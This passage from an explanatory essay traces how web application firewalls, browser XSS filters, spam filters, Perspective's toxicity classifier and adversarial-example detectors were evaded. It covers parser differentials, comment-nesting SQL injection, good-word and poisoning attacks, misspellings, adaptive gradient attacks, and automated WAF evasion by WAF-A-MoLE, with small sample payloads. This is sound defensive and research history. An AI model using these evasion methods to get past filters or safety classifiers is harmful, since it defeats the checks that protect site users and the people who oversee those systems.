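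Like Cohen's proof about viruses, this result rules out a perfect pattern but not a useful one. A long enough regular expression can handle ten levels of brackets, and many programming tools extend regular expressions beyond the strict definition. A WAF also has to stop only the attacks, not recognise every valid command. Only testing can show how often it fails to stop them.

Hansen and Patterson proposed checking the finished command, with the customer's text already in it, against a small safe part of the language. In the pizzeria, the checker would accept only one sentence of the form `Make one pizza for "name".` It would reject the order for Bob however the customer worded it. Patterson's program Dejector did this for SQL, keeping only the grammar rules needed to produce a set of known-good commands. But Hansen and Patterson warned that this was no "silver bullet", since a programmer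 could easily choose a part of the language that wasn't safe.

Dejector also used PostgreSQL's own grammar, which tied it to one version of the database's parser. Sassaman and colleagues considered this an acceptable limitation because several rival tools checked commands against a slightly different version of SQL from the one the database used, which left room for a parser differential.

Sassaman and colleagues belonged to the language-theoretic security school, which treats every input format as a language and urges designers to keep those languages simple. For complicated formats, no general method can decide whether two parsers accept the same inputs. They therefore thought that putting a monitor in front of a weak program replaced one unsolvable problem with another, although it might help somewhat against well-known attacks. They also said that no "80/20" engineering compromise was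 possible, which seems too strong. The theorem rules out a method that works for every pair of parsers, but an engineer has to deal with only one pair and can often reject inputs that the two might read differently.

### One cookie or three

Ristic had met this problem in ModSecurity several years earlier, and described it in a 2005 post, now published as LevelBlue's *External Web Application Protection*. It concerned cookies, the small pieces of text that a browser sends back to a website with each request. Several specifications for cookies existed, and they left many cases open. Ristic's example was this line:

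`Cookie: innocent="; nasty=payload; third="`

| Cookie format | Meaning of the quotation marks | Cookies found |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | None, so every semicolon ends a cookie | `innocent`, `nasty` and `third` |
| Version 1 | Semicolons between them belong to the value | `innocent` only |

The security researcher Stefan Esser pointed out that an attacker could hide a cookie from ModSecurity if the application behind it used a version 0 cookie parser. ModSecurity used a version 1 parser, which handled ordinary cookies in both formats, and Ristic had thought it was really good for that reason. But an attacker could write a cookie header so that the application received a cookie called `nasty` that ModSecurity had not recognized as a cookie, and any rule for checking `nasty` then had nothing to check.

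ModSecurity 1.8.7 therefore came with two parsers. Version 0 became the default, and users had to choose the one that matched their application, which Ristic admitted gave them one more thing to think about. If they chose wrong, the same trick worked in the other direction. A more cautious user could write rules that searched the entire cookie line as plain text. Such a rule doesn't miss any cookies, but it can't target a particular one, so it is harder to make precise. Ristic eventually concluded that a WAF had to be "smart and dumb at the same time".

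### Virtual patches and how to get around them

The 2012 study covered many more differences of this kind. Ristic called each point where the filter has to choose between interpretations a decision point, and looked for requests that made the filter choose wrongly. Ristic bypassed one passive WAF, which inspected copies of the traffic, on the first attempt by adding a full stop to the end of the website's name in the request. The web server ignored the full stop, but the WAF treated the request as being for another site and stopped inspecting it.

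Much of the study concerned virtual patches. A virtual patch is a filter rule that shields a known software flaw until somebody fixes the software. If the pizzeria's order page has a flaw in its "table number" field, a good virtual patch accepts only digits there. This rule is an allowlist, and it is unlikely to break anything else because it covers a single page. Ristic called virtual patching one of the best-loved features of WAFs.

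A virtual patch has to recognise the page and then find the field, and an attacker can interfere with either step. Web servers on Windows ignore capitalisation in a page's address and accept backslashes in place of forward slashes, so an attacker can write an address that reaches the page but doesn't match the rule. PHP changes some field names, for example by removing spaces from the beginning. A rule for the field "table" can therefore miss a field called " table", which PHP then passes to the application as "table".

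The doubled "topping" field works as an evasion because no standard defines how to handle repeated fields. If a customer submits "ham" and then "pineapple", the result depends on the platform.

| Platform | Topping that the application receives |
|---|---|
| Java | ham |
| PHP | pineapple |
| ASP, from Microsoft | ham,pineapple |

ModSecurity and the Core Rule Set also had flaws. The rules were meant to check that each request declared a known data format, but they accepted even part of a format's name because they only searched for the declared text somewhere in the list of permitted names. ModSecurity couldn't parse a request labeled this way and let it through uninspected, while a widely used Java library guessed the format and processed the request.

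Another flaw remained after an earlier repair. In 2009 Esser found that PHP and ModSecurity treated quotation marks in file uploads differently, and ModSecurity's developers added support for the kind of quotation mark they had missed. Ristic later read PHP's source code and found that the difference lay in an earlier step. A small change to Esser's trick made ModSecurity treat an ordinary field as an uploaded file, whose contents it didn't inspect. The developers fixed both flaws after Ristic reported them in June 2012.

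Ristic recommended writing virtual patches that list every field a page expects, how often each may appear and what it may contain, and that reject everything else. This would stop most of the tricks with fields, but only someone who knows the application well can write the list. Ristic wrote that "WAFs can't win" when they protect a whole website, because their makers have to choose between strict and lax defaults without knowing which data formats the site uses.

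### The 2011 ModSecurity challenge

The year before, the ModSecurity team at the security company Trustwave had invited the public to attack their filter. They put ModSecurity and the Core Rule Set in front of four demonstration websites belonging to makers of vulnerability scanners. To win the harder second level, participants had to extract certain information from a site's database without triggering an alert, according to TaoSecurity's *SQL Injection Challenge and Time-Based Security* (2011).

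More than 650 people took part, judging by the number of IP addresses, and nine people or teams won the second level. LevelBlue's *ModSecurity SQL Injection Challenge*, the organisers' account, reports how much effort the winners needed.

| | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent before a working evasion | 433 | 118 |
| Time until a working evasion | 72 hours | 10 hours |

Johannes Dahse's winning entry exploited ModSecurity's normalisation, which removed SQL comments before the filter searched for attacks. Comments are text that the database ignores. The database MySQL has one kind that runs to the end of the line, and another that runs from an opening marker to a closing one. Dahse put the opening marker of the second kind inside a comment of the first kind. MySQL ignored the marker along with the rest of that line, and carried on at the next. ModSecurity treated the marker as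 the start of a long comment, found no end to it, and deleted everything that followed, including the attack, so the pattern that should have caught the attack had nothing to match.

During the contest, the organisers changed some rules to search the text after every clean-up step instead of only at the end. This caught an attempt by another participant, Roberto Salgado, who then found a different way to bypass the rules. The organisers also added rules that treated comment markers as suspicious in themselves.

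Travis Lee, another of the winners, put an undisguised attack into a cookie, and the rules didn't inspect cookies. The organisers then extended the rules to cover them. A team called PT Research used repeated fields against a site that joined them together. The Core Rule Set already had a defence against this, but the organisers had forgotten to switch it on.

After an entry from the developers of sqlmap, a tool that automates SQL injection, the organisers conceded that blocklists of regular expressions "will eventually fail". They added a cruder rule that gave a request extra points if a field contained four or more special characters. The rule would also add points for a harmless order such as "Two pizzas (one large, one small) & a salad - thanks!". The sqlmap developers built variations of their evasion into the tool, so later attackers could use it without spending 72 hours finding it.

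### What defenders hoped to gain

The organisers still saw a use for WAFs after the nine evasions. They argued that a WAF should slow an attack down and make it visible, so that staff could step in. Staff have a good opportunity to do that when an attacker sends 433 suspicious requests over three days, if they are reading the logs.

The challenge is weak evidence for how long a WAF delays attackers. The organisers didn't report how long the same people needed without ModSecurity, and the average covers only those who succeeded. ModSecurity and its rules are also free, so a careful attacker can practise on a private copy and send only the finished attack to the real site. Still, many attackers don't bother. Miroslav Stampar, one of sqlmap's developers, guessed that even blocking a simple list of SQL keywords would keep 95% of attackers away from a quiet website, although the other 5% would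 eventually get in. His figure was offhand, but it fits Ristic's view that WAFs make attacks take more effort without necessarily stopping every attacker.

The case for virtual patches is better, because sometimes the alternative is to do nothing. A company may have no programmers available, or may depend on software whose code it can't change. *Research, Testing, and Mitigation Solutions for Web Application Firewalls Evasion Techniques* (Andorno, 2024) still described WAFs as protection while developers prepare a repair. Andorno also used repeated fields to get an SQL injection past ModSecurity and the Core Rule Set, as PT Research had done 13 years earlier, then blocked it with an additional countermeasure. In another test, Andorno altered an ordinary registration request to create an administrator's account. A general attack pattern is unlikely to catch this, because the request looks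 normal and breaks only the application's own rules.

### Sending commands and data separately

Parameterised queries, used inside the application, are a better remedy for SQL injection. The programmer first gives the database a command with a gap, such as `Make one pizza for [name]`, and then supplies the customer's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value for the gap. If the customer enters `Ana". Make ten pizzas for "Bob`, the database treats the whole entry as a name, and the kitchen still makes one pizza.

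This approach doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so there is no list of bad words to evade. It also accepts a pizza order from a customer named O'Brien, despite the apostrophe. Sassaman and colleagues describe the general idea as giving commands and user input separate channels. Dejector lets the two mix and then checks the result, while a WAF usually has to judge the input without seeing the command.

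The method protects only the commands for which programmers use it, so one forgotten page in a large application can be enough for an attacker. The gap can also normally hold only a value, not, say, the name of a database table. An old application may build its commands from pieces of text in hundreds of places. Changing them all is a lot of work, so its owner may want a WAF in the meantime.

### Scripts in other people's pages

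Browsers have a similar problem with web pages, which mix text with small programs called scripts. Suppose the pizzeria's search page displays "No results for" followed by whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor typed a script and the site inserts it unchanged, the browser runs it as though the pizzeria had written it. An attacker can put the script into a link and persuade a customer to click it. The script can then do anything on the site that the customer can. This attack is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. The link version is called reflected XSS, because the site sends the script straight back. In stored XSS, the site saves the attacker's script and sends it to later visitors.

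MySpace, then a very popular social network, suffered a stored attack in October 2005. Its members could decorate their profiles with HTML, the language of web pages, and MySpace used a blocklist to remove scripts. Samy Kamkar got a script past the blocklist and into his profile. MySpace removed the word "javascript", so he put a line break in the middle of it, which some browsers ignored. He split other banned words into harmless halves that the script joined as it ran. The script made anyone who viewed the profile send Kamkar a friend request, and it copied itself into their profile, where it infected later visitors. Within about a day, more than a million members had sent requests, and MySpace had to take the site offline.

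MySpace's filter had to handle the quirks of every browser its members used, whereas a filter inside a browser would only have to handle that browser's quirks. It could also protect people on websites with unfixed flaws. In reflected XSS, the same script appears in the request and in the page that comes back, so a browser filter could look for attacks by comparing the two.

NoScript, a Firefox extension, began filtering requests with regular expressions in 2007. Microsoft's filter in Internet Explorer 8 also used regular expressions, but it intervened only if suspicious text from the request reappeared in the page the server returned. Microsoft's David Ross said the filter would never be "an XSS [cross-site scripting] panacea".

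In *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters*, Bates, Barth and Jackson (2010) showed how to bypass both of these filters and a third, noXSS. All three inspected a page before the browser parsed it, so they had to predict what the browser would treat as a script. The Internet Explorer filter didn't decode UTF-7, an old character encoding, although the browser did. NoXSS imitated the browser more closely, but it slowed page loading by 14% and still made mistakes.

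Attackers could also turn a filter against a safe website. If a page always contained a script that protected its users, an attacker could make a link to the page with a copy of that script in the address. The filter would find the same script in the request and the page, wrongly flag it as an attack reflected by the site, and disable it. Bates and colleagues used a false positive of this kind to make Internet Explorer damage Facebook's page layout, so that a small third-party application could display a fake login page outside its assigned area. Google had switched the filter off for its own sites, including YouTube.

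### The rise and removal of XSS Auditor

Bates and colleagues proposed putting the filter between the browser's parser and its script engine. There it could check exactly what the browser was about to run, without imitating the parser, and could block a script without damaging the rest of the page. They built this filter, XSSAuditor, and Google turned it on by default in Chrome 4 in 2010.

The filter had no measurable effect on speed. To estimate its coverage, the researchers randomly selected 330 publicly reported XSS flaws and confirmed that 145 were reflected XSS flaws that were still present. The filter was designed to stop 96.5% of these. The researchers based this figure on classifying the flaws and did not try to evade the filter on each one. They fully expected other researchers to find more ways past it.

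In 2014, Stock, Lekies and colleagues, in *Precise client-side protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting*, automatically generated attacks for 1,602 real flaws and got past XSS Auditor in 73% of cases. These were DOM-based flaws, in which a page's own scripts mishandle the attacker's text inside the browser. Some of that text never passed through the HTML parser, so the filter never checked it. Google had also switched the filter off for fragments of pages because the filter slowed some sites down. The test was somewhat unfair to XSS Auditor because its designers had built it for reflected attacks, but Chrome users faced both kinds.

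Chrome's developers also had to decide what XSS Auditor should do after finding a match. At first it removed only the suspicious script, so an attacker could still disable a chosen script on a safe page. From version 57, Chrome blocked the whole page, according to The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*. This created an information leak. Suppose a page contains a script with the customer's favourite topping in it. An attacker's website can load that page repeatedly, each time with a different guess in the address. When the guess is right, the filter finds a match and blocks the page. If the attacker can detect the block, they learn the topping. The same method could reveal more valuable information.

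Chrome's developers found these leaks hard to close, and in 2019 they went back to removing individual scripts, as PortSwigger's *The age of browser XSS filters is over* describes. In *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack*, Braun objected that this brought back the earlier problem.

In July 2019, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Sepez, 2019) announced that Chrome would drop its filter, XSS Auditor. The notice gave five reasons: "Bypasses abound", the filter broke some legitimate sites, there was no good way to respond to a detection, it leaked information between sites, and the leaks were difficult to fix. Another Chrome engineer, Mike West, agreed but wrote, "I wish we could have made this work". Google disabled XSS Auditor in August and removed it in Chrome 78. Microsoft had decided to drop its own filter in 2018.

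Apple kept XSS Auditor in its browser engine, WebKit, until 2021. Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, called it "a great idea in its day" but said the work of maintaining it now far outweighed its small, "perhaps nonexistent" benefit. Fulgham pointed to newer defences such as Content Security Policy, which sets which scripts a browser may run on a website. With such a policy, the browser doesn't have to infer from the text of a request whether a script belongs on the page, but each site's owner has to write the policy.

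## Filters that learn from examples, 2002 to 2022

Somebody has to write and update signatures, allowlists and browser policies. A classifier learns from examples instead, and email users produce them every day when they delete spam.

### A filter that counts words

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules against spam before he tried statistics. The rules worked well at first. According to his essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002), blocking every email that contained the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. But the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

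Graham then took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and had a program count how often each word appeared in each pile. This turned up clues that a person would probably have missed, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red in web pages, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. The filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. These figures come from one person's mailbox, but Graham wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail.

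Graham expected such filters to avoid the main weakness of signatures because they would change along with the spam. If spammers replace a letter in a rude word with a digit, a signature for the old spelling stops matching. But users delete the new messages as spam too, and the learning filter soon counts the odd spelling as stronger evidence than the normal one because it rarely appears in legitimate mail. Obfuscation would then make spam easier to catch. Graham thought that to get past the filter, spammers would have to make their messages indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, which is difficult for a sales pitch.

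Graham later told the interviewer Haskins that he hadn't invented this kind of filter, only a variant that worked well and was easy to build. Other researchers had applied the underlying method, naive Bayes, to spam by 1998.

### How innocent words outvote guilty ones

A naive Bayes filter compares two probabilities: that a message is spam, and that it is legitimate. Taking the logarithm of their ratio turns the calculation into a sum:

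log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

The first term on the right depends on the share of email that is spam. Each word then adds a positive number if it is more common in spam and a negative number if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the total reaches a threshold. The method is "naive" because it assumes that, within each kind of mail, words occur independently. It therefore counts "oven" and "mozzarella" as two separate pieces of evidence, although they often appear together.

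Suppose the pizzeria's owner trains such a filter on the shop's email, half of which is spam. The first term is then zero. With logarithms to base 2, each point doubles the odds that a message is spam. (The example ignores the evidence from words that are absent.)

| Word | Frequency in spam compared with legitimate mail | Points |
|---|---|---|
| winner | 16 times as common | +4 |
| free | 8 times as common | +3 |
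| click | 4 times as common | +2 |
| tonight | a quarter as common | −2 |
| oven | a quarter as common | −2 |
| mozzarella | an eighth as common | −3 |

The owner blocks anything that scores 3 or more, which means odds of at least 8 to 1 that it is spam. A message with the words "winner", "free" and "click" scores 9, or 512 to 1, and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "tonight", "oven" and "mozzarella" at the bottom, which lowers the score to 2, or 4 to 1, and the message gets through. The spammer hasn't disguised or reworded the sales pitch, and a reader can ignore the extra words.

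Graham had already seen this happen by accident. One spam got past his filter because it contained the names of several programming languages, which were common in his mail. They outweighed words like "guarantee", which had a spam probability of almost 98%. Graham pointed out that most other people's filters would probably have caught the same message, so a spammer repeating the trick would need to know which words a particular filter scored as innocent.

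### Finding the good words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how hard it was to find such words. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers using Microsoft's Hotmail had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. They set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%, a high rate that partly reflects mistakes in the volunteers' labels.

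Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Common English words worked, but it usually took more than a thousand of them to get half of the blocked spam through. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and anyone could compile a list of them from public collections of text without sending anything to the filter.

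A spammer with an account behind the filter could do better still by sending test messages. Lowd and Meek started with one legitimate message and one spam message. They changed the legitimate message into the spam message, one word at a time, until the filter classified it as spam. This left them with a message just over the spam threshold. They then added dictionary words to this message, one at a time. Any word that made the message pass was a good word. A longer version of the search also ranked the good words by strength.

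| Method | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found | 59, after 3,083 test messages | 20, after 4,262 |
| Best good words found | 29, after 61,982 test messages | 9, after 68,987 |

Each figure is the number of added words needed to get half of the currently blocked spam past the filter. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam on ordinary mail, but an attacker needed to add only nine words. It gave some words very large weights, which helped its accuracy but also let an attacker change a message's score more by adding one of those words. The filter that was more accurate on ordinary mail was therefore easier to evade for an attacker who could send test messages.

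Some filters were even easier to evade because they counted a word each time it appeared in a message. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed that spammers could exploit this in POPFile, a popular free filter. In the pizzeria example, repeating "mozzarella" would have the same effect as finding several good words.

### Filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to build the spammer's response into the filter. They described filtering as a game between a classifier, which gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, and an adversary, which gains when a spam message passes. Each change the adversary makes to the message reduces that gain. The adversary therefore looks for the changes that get the message through with the smallest reduction, and makes them only if some gain remains.

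In the main example, a delivered spam message was worth 20 units to the spammer and each added word reduced that value by 1, so the spammer could add up to about 20 words. The improved classifier accounted for this by estimating how likely it was that an innocent-looking message was a different message that a spammer had disguised by adding the fewest words needed to get past the filter. The researchers tested both classifiers on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list.

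| Spammer's method | Spam missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Spam missed by the improved classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not applicable |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message once the spammer added words. The improved filter did as well as if there had been no attack, and it wrongly blocked at most one legitimate message. It did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, a simple form of rephrasing.

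These results depend on the two players knowing almost everything about each other. The spammer knew the ordinary filter's word weights. The improved classifier knew how much effort each change took the spammer, and assumed that the spammer would choose the disguise that took the least. A spammer who added a few more words than necessary might have escaped it. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how much an attacker could learn by querying it.

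Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds. In the version where spammers added words, the classifier's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers used a good word heavily, the classifier stopped treating it as a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped the word, so it became a sign of legitimate mail again, and they went back to using it.

### Retraining and poisoning

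Lowd and Meek found that only frequent retraining worked as a defence. Under the strongest good-word attack in their experiment, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and maximum entropy blocked more than 99% less. Both filters recovered almost completely after retraining on 5,000 more messages, in which the spam contained words from the attack.

This test was fairly easy for the retrained filters because the attacker kept using the same list of 1,000 words. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

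Retraining also lets attackers influence the filter, a technique known as poisoning. Suppose a spammer sends the pizzeria messages full of ordinary words such as "table" and "tonight". The owner marks them as spam, and the filter starts to block real bookings. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed an early experiment in which poisoning raised the false positive rate in this way. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable. An attacker who knew more about a particular email could make the filter hide it from its recipient 90% of the time. One of the two defences the researchers tried greatly reduced the damage from the first attack.

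### Why spam filtering worked anyway

Despite all this, spam filters became good enough for daily use. Many did well in a large public comparison in 2005, according to Virus Bulletin. One user reported in Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* that POPFile was 95% accurate within a day of installation, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months. These figures again come from one person's mailbox, but most people who use email today will have had a similar experience.

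The economics of spam explain much of this. Graham estimated that at best 15 people responded to every million spam messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. Spam paid only because sending it cost almost nothing. If filters stop 99% of a spammer's messages, the spammer has to send 100 million to get the 15 responses that one million used to bring. An attacker may need only one success to break into a website, but a spammer's income depends on how many messages get through, so a spam filter can be effective even if it regularly misses a small share of spam.

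Spammers also have to send much the same pitch to many people, and the first few who report it give the filter training examples that protect the rest. Finding good words takes test messages too. Lowd and Meek thought that sending 100,000 of these would be reasonable to get 10 million emails delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts. Personal filters make this harder for the spammer because the good words differ between mailboxes. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password for Graham's mailbox but would have been useless for most others.

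A spammer, unlike someone attacking a database, is also limited in how far they can disguise a message, because it still has to persuade somebody to buy something. Graham predicted that filters would eventually reduce spam to a bland line asking the reader to look at a link.

The filter can also judge who sent a message. Graham's program read the headers, which record the servers that handled the message, so it learned which routes spam tended to take. Large email providers extended this into sender reputation, a record of how much unwanted mail has come from an address, domain or server. Adding "mozzarella" to a message doesn't improve the reputation of the server that sends it. When a server's reputation is ruined, the spammer has to pay for a new server. Reputation can also cause false positives. As Graham noted, an old friend may write from a new address, so a filter can't be too strict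 with unknown senders.

A spam filter's mistakes also do relatively little harm. A spam message that gets through wastes perhaps a second of its reader's time, and most filters put blocked mail in a folder where its owner can still find it. Graham did consider a lost legitimate email about ten times as bad as a delivered spam, and warned that people would stop checking the folder as filters improved. He was wrong to think that good enough filters would make spammers give up.

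### Why unusual traffic is a poor sign of an attack

Network intrusion detection had few of these advantages. Researchers hoped to use anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. Such a program needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it could catch attacks nobody had seen before. Many academic studies reported good results, but few operators used the method on live networks.

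Sommer and Paxson tried to explain the gap in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), arguing that machine learning is much better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and treats everything else as suspect. This works only if its examples cover everything normal, which is the "closed world" assumption of the title.

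Real networks aren't closed in this sense. Their traffic varies enormously, even from hour to hour, and people constantly install new programs or misconfigure old ones. If the pizzeria receives its first order for 200 pizzas, someone may just be getting married. An alarm shows only that the order is rare, so somebody has to investigate whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson called this a semantic gap. Each investigation takes an analyst's time, and as Axelsson showed, most alarms are false when attacks are rare enough.

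Laboratory tests tended to hide these problems. Companies rarely share their network traffic because it contains private information, so researchers often used public data from a simulated network of the late 1990s. A detector could do well on this data and still be useless on a real network ten years later. Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for learning in intrusion detection, but they recommended aiming it at a narrow, well-defined kind of attack instead of everything new, and studying why it succeeds or fails.

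### One swapped letter and the word "not"

By 2017, companies were also using learned filters on public discussion. Google and its sister organisation Jigsaw released Perspective, a service that scored comments for "toxicity" from 0 to 100%. They trained it on comments rated by panels of ten people. *The New York Times* planned to use the scores to flag comments for its human moderators.

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) typed altered versions of the service's own sample comments into its public demonstration page in the month Google released it. Altering a single comment produced both false negatives and false positives.

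| Comment | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| It's stupid and wrong | 89% |
| It's stuipd and wrong | 17% |
| It's not stupid and wrong | 83% |

The swapped letters cut the score by 72 percentage points, though a human reader hardly notices them. Adding "not" reversed the insult but cut the score by only 6 points. In another comment, putting a full stop inside the word "stupid" lowered the score from 86% to 2%. A change that worked on a word in one comment usually worked in others, so a user could build a dictionary of misspellings that got past the filter.

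Graham had expected learning to defeat this kind of trick. But a filter can learn that a misspelling is suspicious only after it has seen enough labelled examples of it, and a single word has a huge number of possible misspellings. Graham gave unknown words a spam probability of 40%, because he thought they were probably fairly innocent, and Perspective scored most random or misspelled words at 34%. In both systems, a sender could therefore lower a very bad word's score by making the word unfamiliar. Hosseini and colleagues suggested running a spelling checker first, a form of normalisation, but warned that this might increase false alarms.

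They tested only nine comments, so their results don't show how often Perspective failed in practice. Its developers described it as early research. Perspective later improved "in leaps and bounds", according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), which also examined why it had given high scores to harmless comments that mentioned race, religion or gender. Most of the training comments that contained such terms were toxic, so the model learned to treat the terms as signs of toxicity. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) reported "troubling shortcomings" in a later version on a new set of difficult comments.

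People kept using Perspective API despite this. OODA Loop reported that Jigsaw was handling about 500 million requests a day by 2021. The service is due to close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Adversarial examples

Hosseini and colleagues borrowed the term "adversarial example" from image research. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, although a person would see little or no difference. Researchers had demonstrated these attacks on neural networks in 2013.

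To make one, an attacker with a copy of the network calculates the gradient, which is how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score for, say, "cat". The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that moves the score as intended, then recalculates and repeats. As with adding good words, many small effects add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and if changing each one shifts the score by only 0.01 points, together they shift it by about 31.

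Nobody found a reliable way to make networks classify such images correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know there was a detector, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew how its makers had trained it but didn't have a copy of it.

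One detector was a network trained to put adversarial images in a separate category. On pictures of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the network with the detector included, the attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger on average. None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew everything about it.

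The most effective detector switched parts of the network off at random and checked whether its answers stayed the same. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for this detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. If they had stopped there, it would have looked moderately good. They found that their attack used a badly chosen mathematical objective, replaced it, and then succeeded 98% of the time. On small colour photographs, the detector forced them to make changes about five times as large, but a person still couldn't see them.

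### Defences that hid the directions

Other defences seemed to stop gradient attacks altogether. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless, or "obfuscated" (a different sense from obfuscated messages). Some added a processing step with sudden jumps, so the gradient didn't exist or pointed the wrong way. Others made random changes to the image, so the gradient differed each time.

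The adversarial images still existed, and the attacker only needed another way to find them. If a processing step leaves the image almost unchanged, the attacker can run it normally but ignore it when calculating directions. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the directions over many runs. With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences, leaving their accuracy between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh.

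The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial images and train the network to classify them correctly. The stronger one still classified 47% of the attacked colour photographs correctly, well below the 95% of ordinary images that an undefended network gets right. The attacks didn't contradict its developers' claims. Adversarial training gave partial protection, mainly against the kind of small change used in training.

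### Testing against an attacker who adapts

These failures changed how researchers tested defences. In 2017, almost none tried attacks designed for the specific defence they were proposing. By 2020, nearly all did, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues checked whether this was enough by attacking thirteen recent defences, and got past all of them.

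One defence added random noise to each image and checked how the network's scores changed, on the theory that they would hardly change for an ordinary image but would change a lot for an adversarial one. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that existing attacks produced images about which the network was either unusually sure or unusually unsure, and that the detector was responding to this. They altered the attack image until the network gave it nearly the same scores as an ordinary image from another category, and detection fell to 17%. When they also accounted for the noise, it fell to 0%, which was lower than the rate at which the detector flagged ordinary images.

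Many of the original tests had reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence. This is a poor test because a weak defence can stop any single attack it was built for. If the pizzeria's filter caught a thousand hyphenated spellings of "pineapple", that would not show whether it could catch the word spelled backwards. The same problem affects any test that uses a fixed collection of old attacks, including many later tests of guard models. The defence's developers have usually seen those attacks, which were made by people who had never seen the defence.

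Tramèr and colleagues therefore recommended treating old attacks only as a basic check. The main test should come from someone who studies the defence, finds its weakest part and designs an attack for it, preferably a simple one. They didn't think an automated tool could replace this work. A defender would have to show that no attack works, so even a failed attack of this kind proves little by itself, as Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the random detector shows.

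One design, which used a separately trained detector for each category, did not collapse completely. On the researchers' measure of robustness, one version fell from 30% to 11% and another from 55% to 37%. More attack steps hardly reduced the scores further, so Tramèr and colleagues thought the lower scores were probably close to the true robustness.

All these image tests were demanding because they gave the attacker full knowledge of how the defence worked, which the operator of a commercial filter would try to keep secret. But they were also lenient, because they allowed only tiny changes to each image. A spammer can add a whole paragraph as long as somebody still reads the advertisement, and Lowd and Meek's attack needed only verdicts from the filter.

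## Web application firewalls under automated testing and in emergencies, 2020 to 2026

By 2020, some makers of web application firewalls (WAFs), including Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, had added classifiers to their products. This spared them some of the work of writing a rule for every way to phrase an attack. But an attacker who can see a classifier's score can write a program to lower it.

### Letting a program find the way past

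Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues (2020), in *WAF-A-MoLE*, described a program that rewrites SQL injection attacks until they get past a filter. It starts with an attack that the filter blocks and makes small changes that don't affect what the database does, such as switching letters between upper and lower case, inserting comments, writing a number in another notation or adding a condition that is always true. The filter scores each new version, and the program continues from the one with the lowest score until a version falls below the threshold for blocking. If further changes stop lowering the score, the program can go back to an earlier version and try different ones.

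The score can greatly reduce the number of attempts a program needs. Suppose an attack passes only after six particular changes in the right order, with seven kinds of change to choose from at each step. Without the score, a program has 7^6, or 117,649, sequences to try. If each correct step lowers the score, a program guided by it needs at most 7 × 6 = 42 attempts. Real scores are less reliable guides, because a change that lowers the score at first can lead to a dead end.

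Demetrio and colleagues tried the program on nine classifiers. Eight had correctly sorted at least 90% of a test set of 16,000 database queries, while the ninth flagged nearly everything. All nine classified the starting attack as malicious with full confidence, but a single guided run got past each one. The researchers compared this with the best result from 100 runs that changed the attack at random. Random changes worked well against WAF-Brain, a small neural network that processes five characters at a time, but failed against the four versions of SQLiGoT, which records which parts of a query appear near each other.

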